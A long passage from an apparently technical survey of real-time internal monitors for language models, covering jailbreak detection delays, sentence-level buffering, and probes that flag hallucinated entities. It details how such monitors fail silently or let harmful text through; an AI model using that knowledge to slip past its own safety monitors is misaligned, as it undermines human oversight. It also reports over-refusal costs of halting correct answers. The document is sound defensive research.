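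Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains several of the obstacles. With continuous batching, the software merges tokens from many users into one long list at each step and replaces finished requests with new ones, so a row of numbers that belongs to one user may soon belong to another. The software also splits long prompts into pieces and processes them separately, so the hidden states of one prompt arrive in parts. A very large model runs on several chips, each of which may hold only part of a result. When Goodfire collected hidden states from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, its engineers copied them only at points where eight chips had already combined their partial results.

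A further obstacle is the CUDA graph, a recording of all the operations in one pass. The software replays this recording so that the main processor doesn't have to start each operation separately (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026). Ordinary monitoring code does not run during a replay unless engineers build its operations into the recording. Monitors that read attention maps, such as LEMON, have another difficulty, because the usual fast method of computing attention never stores the complete maps.

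*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) reports that naively running probes at every step cut the number of tokens the system could produce per second by 52.8%. These probes measure how a model uses its attention memory, not whether the text is safe, but they also add computation during generation. In another test, the probes appeared not to slow the system at all. Their counters had not moved during the entire workload, because the recording didn't include the probes and they never ran. An operator who checked only the speed could have concluded that the monitor was working without slowing the system.

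Mixing up users is just as serious, because a moving average is useful only if it stays with the reply it describes. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the software neither tied the monitor's state to individual requests nor cleared it for new ones. It released 878 responses that the same rules would otherwise have refused. The complete system does both, and it holds text until the required check has finished. It also distinguishes a failed check from one that never came due because the reply ended first, and it never treats a failed check as permission to release the text.

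With these safeguards, the system kept at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput, compared with 17% to 85% for the methods that other designs need to connect monitors. A probe-based policy cut the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench from 39.4% to 3.3%, but raised false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.8% to 3.1%. Blum and colleagues, who compile monitors into the recorded pass, also report negligible overhead. Internal monitoring can therefore run fast in service, but only with careful engineering.

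Tools for collecting hidden states don't necessarily help a monitor stop replies. According to vLLM's *extract hidden states* page, the feature writes each request's states to a file, and operators have to turn off prompt splitting to use it. Goodfire copies states off the chips in the background so that the model doesn't have to wait. Both approaches suit collecting training data. A monitor that stops replies can instead compute its score on the chip and pass on a single number.

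### How many tokens an alarm needs

A faster monitor still cannot detect a jailbreak before signs of it appear in the model's hidden states. In the jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues tracked, the hidden states of Vicuna-7B moved towards the malicious region almost immediately, but those of Llama-2-7B stayed on the safe side for more than 37 tokens. TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens on average for most kinds of attack. For DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the average was about 86 tokens, or 1.7 seconds of output at 50 tokens per second.

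These counts run from the start of the reply, and the paper does not mark where the harmful content begins. They are therefore upper limits on the average detection delay. For example, an alarm at token 33 comes 31 tokens after the harmful instructions began if they started at token 2, but only 2 tokens after if they followed a harmless 30-token introduction.

Part of the delay comes from the operator's own choice of smoothing. Suppose scores are 0 in ordinary text and 1 in harmful text, and the alarm goes off when a moving average reaches 0.6. One acceptable reply in ten contains a burst of mistaken 1s, and after each token the burst has a 50% chance of continuing. Reducing the weight on the latest score has this effect:

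| Weight on latest score | Harmful tokens before the alarm | Acceptable replies interrupted | Holding time at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1 | 10% | 20 ms |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 40 ms |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.5% | 60 ms |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.6% | 100 ms |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.04% | 180 ms |

(The second column includes the token that sets off the alarm, so it is also the size of the buffer.)

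In this example, eight more tokens of delay remove nearly all the false interruptions. Real bursts can last much longer, as in the reply about quarry blasting, where no reasonable amount of smoothing would help.

TrajGuard's tests on Vicuna-7B show the same trade. Liu and colleagues varied the number of consecutive tokens that must exceed the threshold before the judge steps in:

| Tokens in a row | Added false positives | Attacks that succeeded |
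|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 5% |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 10% |

(The paper prints the last column as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 with a percent sign, but its main results give the same quantity as a fraction.)

The top of the table shows false positives even though the judge has to confirm each alarm. An oversensitive monitor raises more alarms, which gives the judge more chances to confirm a false one, so a second-stage check reduces the harm from such a monitor but doesn't remove it.

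Widening the averaging window from 4 to 12 tokens lowered both the added false positives, from 2.4 to 1.3 points, and successful attacks, from 7% to 3%. Averaging over more tokens apparently removed noise that had been hiding attacks and causing false alarms. The researchers still chose 8 tokens to keep the delay short.

### Releasing text by the sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back text one sentence at a time. Its guard is a separate model that reads text, but the release method would work equally well with an internal monitor. The writing model's tokens go into a hidden buffer. When a sentence is complete, the guard checks the request and the reply so far while the model writes the next sentence. If the guard finds no problem, the user sees the completed sentence. Otherwise, the software can discard that sentence and whatever the model has written since.

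A sentence gives the guard more information than a single token, but the guard still needs training on incomplete replies. On WildGuardTest, a guard trained only on complete replies detected 61% of unsafe replies within two sentences. Adding partial replies to the training data raised this to 89%.

Across five datasets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It flagged an average of 80% at the first sentence, before the user had seen any text. For the roughly 10% caught at the second sentence, the user had already seen the first. On StreamSafe, the researchers' own dataset, where replies include the model's reasoning, SentGuard caught only 55% at the first sentence and 90% by the second. When a reply was caught at the second sentence, the first may have been a harmless introduction, in which case showing it did no damage.

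SentGuard also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies (about one in 13) at some point. That is too many unless a flag only triggers a second check.

The delay a guard adds depends on whether the model waits for it. Yu and colleagues calculated this delay by replaying recorded replies, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 pieces of about ten tokens each. Each check takes 36 ms. If the model pauses for all 16, the reply finishes 576 ms late. If the model keeps writing during the checks, only the last check delays the reply, by 36 ms. The delay stays at 36 ms as long as the model takes longer to write a piece than the guard takes to check it. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes ten tokens in about 31 ms, so the guard falls behind and the total delay rises to about 103 ms.

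Those figures measure when the reply ends, not how long the user waits for the first words. At 20 tokens per second, the first ten-token piece takes 500 ms to write and 36 ms to check, so the user sees the first text after 536 ms instead of 50 ms. With a first sentence of 25 tokens, the wait would be almost 1.3 seconds. After that, buffering is hard to notice because the text arrives in whole sentences, and someone who reads about five tokens per second needs two seconds for each ten-token piece, by which time the next ones are ready.

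An internal monitor would save most of the 36 ms, but the model would still take just as long to write the sentence. A small buffer would not make up for slow detection either. TrajGuard typically detects an attack 18 to 33 tokens into a reply, so at 50 tokens per second an operator would have to hold back up to 0.7 seconds of text to cover the delay. When an attack takes longer than average to detect, some text would still reach the user.

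A short answer such as "Charles Darwin" would be complete before such a buffer released any text, so the operator could check the whole reply instead of judging it token by token. Stopping partway is most useful for long replies, where it can also save computing. SentGuard stopped unsafe replies after 5% to 27% of their tokens, depending on the dataset, and saved between 64 and 451 tokens per reply on average.

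## Detecting fabricated facts while they are being written

Factual errors are hardest to handle in long replies, which can mix true and false details. If a biography gets the birthplace right but invents a prize, a monitor has to flag the prize, because a verdict on the whole text is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag individual fabricated details, and then used them to halt answers.

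### Labelling names, dates and citations

Most systems that check long replies break the text into claims and look up evidence for each one. These claims are usually reworded, so they don't match exact tokens in the reply, and the system can't extract them until a sentence is complete. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled entities: people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies a specific run of tokens, and a monitor can judge it as soon as it appears.

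The researchers wanted replies with plenty of invented detail, so they took LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and added about ten times as many. The new prompts ask for as many specific details as possible on specialised topics, famous people, landmark court cases and research questions that call for references. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each reply, looked for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure fact can get the same label as an invented one.

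A human annotator who checked 50 of the entities agreed with the labelling model on 84% of them. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out as an entity, and missed the rest because it didn't pick them out. Because the probes are trained and tested on the same kind of label, labelling errors limit both the accuracy of the probes and the precision of the results.

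### Training on the most telling token

The probe is the single weighted sum described earlier, applied to a layer about 95% of the way up the stack. Copying an entity's label to all its tokens would repeat, on a small scale, the problem with whole-reply labels. In the paper's example, "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, highest p_i in s)

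The left-hand sum runs over all tokens i, and the right-hand sum over all entities s. The label y is 1 for a hallucinated entity and its tokens, and 0 for everything else. Tokens inside entities have a weight w_i of 10, and other tokens have a weight of 1 because they are far more numerous. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the loss covers every token at the start but only the highest-scoring token in each entity by the end.

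Suppose "born in 2002" is false and its four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Before weighting, their separate cross-entropies add up to 5.91, mostly because of the harmless words "born" and "in". The highest-score term is only 0.11, because one high score in the span is enough to keep it small. If the date is true, the same scores give a highest-score term of 2.30, and training lowers the 0.9.

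A probe trained this way may not flag a false entity until the token that makes it false, which can be the entity's last. To keep a false date from the reader, an operator therefore has to withhold every token of the date until the probe has checked the last one. In one set of replies, the median labelled entity was five tokens long, and about one in ten was longer than 13.

### Results on long answers

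The main rival method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's meaning varies when it answers repeatedly. At each entity, the researchers went back to the text just before it and had the model write ten continuations. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations that meant the same thing, and the score is

H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. If all ten give 1859 as the date, H is 0. If seven give 1859, two 1860 and one 1862, H is 0.80. But H is also 0 when the model gives the same wrong date ten times. In long text, ten different continuations may also all be true, because a biography can go on in many ways.

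The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual replies) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench (long medical replies) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
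| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long replies, including the medical ones, which were not used in training. On short answers, measures that need less computation can do as well. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. The TriviaQA scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

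Asking a model whether it has hallucinated works badly on long text. When Obeso and colleagues asked a model whether a particular sentence in its own reply contained a hallucination, AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers.

With a recall of about 70% and a 10% false positive rate, the monitor would raise an average of four false flags on a page with 40 correct entities. If the page also contained five fabricated entities, the monitor would catch three or four of them, so about half of its flags would be wrong. Stopping the page at the first flag would be impractical because, if errors were independent, only about 1.5% of pages with 40 correct entities would avoid a false flag. To raise only one false flag in every ten such pages, the monitor would need a false positive rate of 0.25%, and the paper doesn't report recall at that level.

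Even four flags may be an underestimate, because the researchers evaluated only the labelled entities. A high score on an ordinary word between them doesn't count as an error. Those words also no longer contribute to the loss by the end of training, when ω reaches 1.

### What the adapters change

A linear probe alone does not change the model that writes the text, but the best results also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which do. These are small trainable additions to the model's layers. Where a layer multiplies by a large matrix W, it now multiplies by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers. Obeso and colleagues train the adapters together with the probe so that the hidden states separate true entities from false ones more clearly. Because the model also uses those hidden states to choose its next token, the adapters change its writing too.

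On Llama-3.1-8B, unconstrained adapters lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. To limit this damage, the researchers penalized any departure from the original model's token probabilities. With a fairly strong penalty, MMLU accuracy was 71.2% and the judge preferred the adapted model 53% of the time. AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890, well above the linear probe's 0.854.

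The results in the table come from the paper's default setting, which constrains the model much less. On Llama-3.1-8B, that setting reduced MMLU accuracy to 67.4% and the preference rate to 34%. The headline AUROC of 0.90 therefore probably came with worse answers, which the AUROC does not measure. Judging by the smaller model's figures, though, an operator could avoid the damage and keep most of the gain.

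### Answering "I don't know"

Obeso and colleagues tested halting on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model may answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. They monitored each answer with a probe whose adapters had the stronger penalty. If any token's score crossed the threshold, the software stopped the answer and returned a reply such as "I don't know".

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Multiplying these rates together gives the number of right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions:

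| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, and about half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucinations meaningfully requires removing about half of the correct answers too, which is impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

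Four out of five of these halts were justified, but mainly because the model was wrong so often. If a model got 90% of its answers right, and the monitor stopped the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as in this test, 1,000 answers would lead to about 83 justified halts and 495 unjustified ones. This estimate is pessimistic, since easier questions would probably set off fewer false alarms, but it shows that one can infer little from a test on which most answers are wrong.

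SimpleQA is also a favourable case for stopping because each answer contains one fact. Stopping a long reply would also prevent the model from writing all the true material that would have followed.

### Mathematics, other models' text and false relations

Solutions to mathematics problems contain few names or dates, so for the MATH test the researchers used the highest token score in each solution. The linear probe reached 0.86, although its training labels covered only entities. It must have learned something broader than how to recognise invented names, but the test doesn't show what.

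Probes trained on long replies also work well on short ones, with an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. But on long replies, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on long replies, however many examples they had. Question sets with known answers take much less work to label than long replies, but they are evidently a poor substitute as training data.

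A probe can also detect fabricated facts in text that another model wrote, if the probe's own model processes that text. AUROC was then usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's replies. This requires running a second model, so it loses the low computational overhead of an internal monitor, but it would work for a model whose hidden states can't be accessed. Larger models were better detectors, but their replies were harder to check, perhaps because they contain true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned.

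The method's main weakness is detecting false relations between real entities. A reply may name a real scientist and a real academy but falsely say that the academy elected the scientist, so no single entity is fabricated. In such cases the labelling model sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which gave the probe some examples to learn from, but these were a minority. The method also doesn't specifically target faulty reasoning or statements that contradict a document the user supplied.

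### SingProbe: labels for whole replies

*SingProbe Technical Report* takes the cheaper approach to labels. Ant Group's researchers label a whole reply as hallucinated if it is wrong, fabricated or unsupported, and as acceptable if it is correct or an honest refusal. To find the relevant tokens, they weight the loss towards high scores, much as Anthropic does for harmful content. But early in training the scores mean little, and weighting would favour whichever tokens happened to start high. They therefore make the weighting depend on how much the scores differ:

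β = std(p)/τ, kept between 0 and 1

a_t = exp(β·p_t/T) / Σ_s exp(β·p_s/T)

Here p_t is the score at token t, std(p) is the standard deviation of the scores, and τ and T are constants. If two tokens score 0.2 and 0.8 and T = 0.2, their weights are both 0.5 when β is 0, and 0.05 and 0.95 when β is 1.

The monitor reads one shallow, one middle and one deep layer through a small attention block. It has between 2 and 12 million parameters, depending on the model, and adds less than 0.5% to the time between tokens.

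On six collections of existing replies, SingProbe had an average AUROC of 0.801 with the 124-billion-parameter model Ling-3.0-flash. DRIFT, the best of the other hidden-state detectors in the comparison, had 0.800. Scores on individual collections ranged from 0.60 to 0.97. When the model wrote its own answers to seven other question sets, SingProbe's average was 0.727 and DRIFT's was 0.655. The two tests use different questions, so live generation may not explain the whole drop, but the lower figure is closer to what an operator would see. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, SingProbe scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

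Both tests scored each reply by its highest-scoring token, so the results show whether SingProbe can tell good replies from bad ones, but not whether it flags the false detail itself. Obeso and colleagues' more expensive labels make it possible to test this.

With three layers, SingProbe reached an AUROC of 0.968 for harmful replies and 0.796 for hallucinated ones. So hidden states carry a sign of both defects, but the sign is much weaker for factual errors.

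SingProbe-Med, a specialised version, monitors a medical model with 100 billion parameters. It estimates whether the text is making a clinically important statement, whether the reply is heading for a harmful conclusion, whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens, and whether an error has just become identifiable. Combining the first two estimates gave a recall of 51.7% at a 10% false positive rate, 32.4% at 5% and 12.0% at 1%. The reported precision at the 1% false positive rate is 96.8%, but the report's figures imply that about 70% of the test replies were harmful. If only one reply in 100 were harmful, precision at the same setting would be about 11%.

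SingProbe-Med steers the text after an alarm instead of stopping it. For a limited stretch, it lowers the scores of tokens favoured by a copy of the model that the researchers trained to make medical errors. The full method made 12.6% of wrong answers safe and another 12.5% uncertain, but it made 1.8% of safe answers worse. The rates reported for all replies and for those in which the method intervened imply that it intervened in about 83% of wrong answers and 27% of safe ones, so the corrections depend on a far looser setting than the one used for the recall figures above. In 55% of the harmful replies in which the method intervened, it did so no later than the point where the error became identifiable.

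### Other ways to judge each token

One possible improvement is to replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, did this on Qwen2.5-7B with labels from Obeso and colleagues. They report that AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the paper prints identical values for AUROC and accuracy, so one column is probably a mistake. Recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%, which suggests that the weighted sum is not the main obstacle.

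A monitor in live use also has to detect where each entity begins and ends, whereas Obeso and colleagues' tests supplied the boundaries. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a separate probe to find them by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the previous token. Another probe then predicts whether the entity is hallucinated. The pipeline uses probes like these to supply rewards for training a model.

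Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, do without labels for true and false tokens. Their system scores each candidate for the next token by

score = 0.6 · cos(h, h̄) + 0.4 · P

where P is the model's probability for the token, h is the hidden state it would produce and h̄ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A candidate needs at least 0.4 to pass. Suppose "1859" and "1861" both have a cosine of 0.9, as two years in the same sentence might, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. They score 0.74 and 0.66, so both pass. The score favours tokens that fit the passage, and a plausible wrong date fits it nearly as well as the right one.

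Later stages of Token-Guard score whole passages, rewrite weak ones and may return "cannot answer". With Llama-3.1-8B, average F1, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 28 to 51 on seven datasets, while the best competing method reached 35. This large gain was measured on the complete system, which also instructs the model to rely on the supplied text, so it does not show that the token score can recognise a false statement.

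Other detectors read only the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Min, Pang and colleagues trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to mark the wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. Four language models supplied the training labels, which were weighted by how well they matched those of two stronger models. On the test set Math-500, the smallest detector had an F1 of 64 on wrong solutions, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model more than 50 times its size. The largest detector scored only 65, but it wrongly flagged 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 5.2% for the smallest. At that rate, a correct 300-token solution would still contain about four flagged tokens, so these detectors are better suited to highlighting text for review than to stopping generation.

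Hallucinated tokens usually come in runs, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses this to improve detection. In RAGTruth, a collection of replies based on supplied documents, the word after a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the word after a supported one. Itkin's detector combines overlap with the document, a check for contradictions and how improbable each word is under a small language model. Scoring words separately gave an AUROC of 0.73, and using a network that processes them as a sequence raised it to 0.84.

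That network reads the text in both directions, so it needs the finished reply. A one-way version could run during writing, but knowing that errors continue mostly helps to mark the rest of a false passage, and a monitor has to catch the opening words to stop it. The detector's F1 was also only 0.24 at a threshold of 0.5, because fewer than 6% of the words were hallucinated and false alarms were common.

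### Estimating the risk before the first token

A monitor can also read the model's hidden states for the prompt and estimate how likely the model is to get the answer wrong. If the estimate is high, the system could search the web, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer, before the user has seen any output.

In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) train such a probe to predict how often the model will answer a question wrongly. They have the model answer each question ten times and use the share of wrong answers as the target. If nine of ten answers to the question about *The Origin of Species* name Darwin, the target is 0.1. The usual method labels each question 0 or 1 based on the model's single most probable answer, which hides how often the model would be wrong when tokens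 are drawn at random. The probe also learns which tokens of the prompt to weight most heavily.

The table compares AUROC for this probe with that of a similar one that reads the states after the answer.

| Model | SQuAD, before / after | Natural Questions, before / after | HotpotQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.73 |
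| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.73 |

Judging early makes little difference on SQuAD and Natural Questions, which have short answers. On HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine several facts, the early probe can do much worse than the later one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev explain that in longer or more complex answers, more of the uncertainty arises during writing. The early probe does better in one cell, but this probably reflects differences in training, since an answer adds information about whether it is right.

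An early estimate is the same whether the model later writes "Charles" or "Alfred". For long replies, it may also differ little between prompts. If a reply names 40 entities and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, the reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one error, and a warning about the whole reply doesn't identify which entities are false.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, strengthen the early signal by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, their probe, read before the answer, outperformed an ordinary linear probe that reads the finished answer. But the added vectors alter the hidden states, so an operator has to process the prompt a second time or let the vectors influence the reply. A probe on states the model already computes requires neither.

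The gains also depend on the questions being similar to those in the training data. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained the probe on two of their three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested it on the third, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63. An operator who trained this probe on trivia and mathematics would learn almost nothing from its scores on medical questions.

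## Why an unusual internal state does not mean a false statement

The third premise of the argument for halting is that a hidden state outside the expected region means bad output. When the bad output is a factual error, the premise runs together four properties:

- A statement is unfamiliar to the model if the training text contained little about its subject.
- The model is uncertain if it spreads probability over several incompatible answers.
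- An answer is not recalled if it doesn't depend on anything the model learned about the subject of the question.
- A statement is false if the world is not as it describes.

The first three concern the model and its training, so they may leave traces in the hidden states. The fourth concerns the world. Often all four occur together. Asked where an obscure person was born, a model may spread its probability over many cities and write a wrong one, and a monitor can catch the error by reacting to any of the first three. Harder cases separate them:

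| Case | Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Not recalled | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconception: the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Rare true fact: a little-known botanist's birth date, correctly remembered | **yes** | often | no | no |
| Fact that changed after training: Elizabeth II is the British monarch | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Line of fiction: Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | no | no | no | only if read as fact |
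| Lucky guess: an obscure person's birthplace | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| False link: Ada Lovelace was married to Charles Babbage | no | often not | no | **yes** |

These are typical answers derived from the definitions, not measurements. A monitor that reacts to the first three properties would tend to miss the misconception, the outdated fact and the false marriage, and might interrupt the rare fact and the lucky guess.

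The conclusion is firmest for the outdated fact, because hidden states depend only on the model's weights and the text it has processed. Suppose a model trained in 2021 wrote the sentence about Elizabeth II on 7 September 2022 and again, after the same prompt, on 9 September. The queen died on 8 September, but the hidden states would be the same both times, so a monitor that reads only those states would give both sentences the same score. A probe could learn that statements about office-holders often go out of date, but it could not learn which ones already have.

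There is some indirect evidence in the case of misconceptions. Nielsen and colleagues' density model did much worse on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions, than on ordinary question sets.

A probe with only two labels, true and false, has no label for fiction, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) introduced a probe with more than two classes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used that probe to study two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the one about Bikini Bottom, and others used made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". In one experiment, the researchers put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt and then asked the model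 whether a real fact was correct. Across 21 models, the statements with made-up names generally disrupted the models' answers more, and models often stopped affirming more than half of the true statements they had affirmed before. Familiarity therefore affects a model's behaviour even when truth is held constant.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

The false marriage in the table belongs to a class of errors that researchers have measured directly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide wrong answers by how the model arrives at them. An unassociated hallucination has no strong basis in what the model learned about the subject. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading association. In the paper's example, the training text often mentions Barack Obama near "Chicago", so the model says he was born there instead of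 in Honolulu. (The paper's example of the same association giving a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so the error is evidently an easy one to make.)

The researchers took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote 12,293 prompts asking for someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed them, always choosing the most probable token. To see whether an answer depended on the person in the question, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

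JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the block. Suppose the model first gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 and everything else a combined 0.1. If blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" to 0.5, the divergence is 0.10. If blocking lowers it only to 0.85, the divergence is 0.003, and the name evidently had little effect on the answer.

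A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. This cut-off is strict, because many correct answers must also fall below it. On Llama, 3,506 answers were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations, so about 16% of the errors were associated, compared with 14% on Mistral. The researchers did not divide the correct answers in the same way, so lucky guesses count as factual recall.

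Associated hallucinations and correct answers had similar internal states. The silhouette coefficient measures how well two groups of points separate, from near 0 when they overlap to near 1 when they are distinct. For Llama's hidden states just before the answer, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones. The next-token probabilities were also concentrated on a few candidates for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, so high confidence did not indicate that an answer was correct.

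The selection method explains part of this similarity, because an answer had to depend strongly on the name to count as associated. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their results on attention. They found the same similarity when they corrupted the hidden states directly. That test played no part in the labelling, so the selection method probably doesn't explain all of the similarity.

They then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives AUROC for unassociated hallucinations first, then for associated ones.

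| Signal | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.63 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.89 / 0.46 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.62 |

At the strictest threshold the paper reports for Llama, the first probe caught 84% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers.

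An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the hidden states also contained some information about associated errors. The paper claims only that the states mainly reflect recall, and the results support that. A better probe might also narrow the gap, since this one read only the last layer and other researchers often get better results from earlier layers.

A single average can hide this weakness. If 16% of errors are associated, a detector that scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones has an overall AUROC of 0.89. The share of associated errors also depends on who the questions are about. Cheang and colleagues sorted people by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. Among the least viewed, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly a third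 of all errors. Well-known people probably come up more often in users' questions than in a sample from Wikidata. If so, a test on such a sample would overstate the share of errors a monitor catches in use.

Training the model to decline doesn't avoid the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that would lead it to produce unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused questions that would lead to associated hallucinations about as often (28%) as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Fine-tuning on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

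These findings all come from short completions about people, generated by two fairly small models. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on long replies but didn't report associated and unassociated errors separately, so their results don't show how well the probes detect the harder kind.

### The case that hidden states do encode truth

Some probes work on statements that share neither subject nor wording with their training data, where a probe that merely recognised familiar subjects or wording should fail. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, comparing each with a classifier that sees only the wording of the statements. The probes and classifiers learned from statements comparing numbers, then judged translations from Spanish to English. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time, while the probes on models with 13 and 70 billion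 parameters were both right 97% of the time. The two kinds of statement have very little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is strong evidence that the hidden states contain a signal closely related to truth.

The signal is less reliable in other transfers. When training used only "larger than" and the test used only "smaller than", the wording classifier was wrong every time, because the same two numbers in the same order make one statement true and the other false. The probe on the smaller model was right 7% of the time, so it had apparently learned something close to the wording rule. The probe on the larger model was right 55% of the time.

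This fits with *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent "truth directions" only in more capable models. A truth direction is a line through hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate. If more capable models separate them better, today's best models might give better results than Cheang and colleagues found. But Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that these directions vary with the layer, the task and the instructions in the prompt. They appear in earlier layers for factual statements and later layers for reasoning. A monitor that reads one fixed layer may therefore work for only part of a reply that mixes facts and reasoning.

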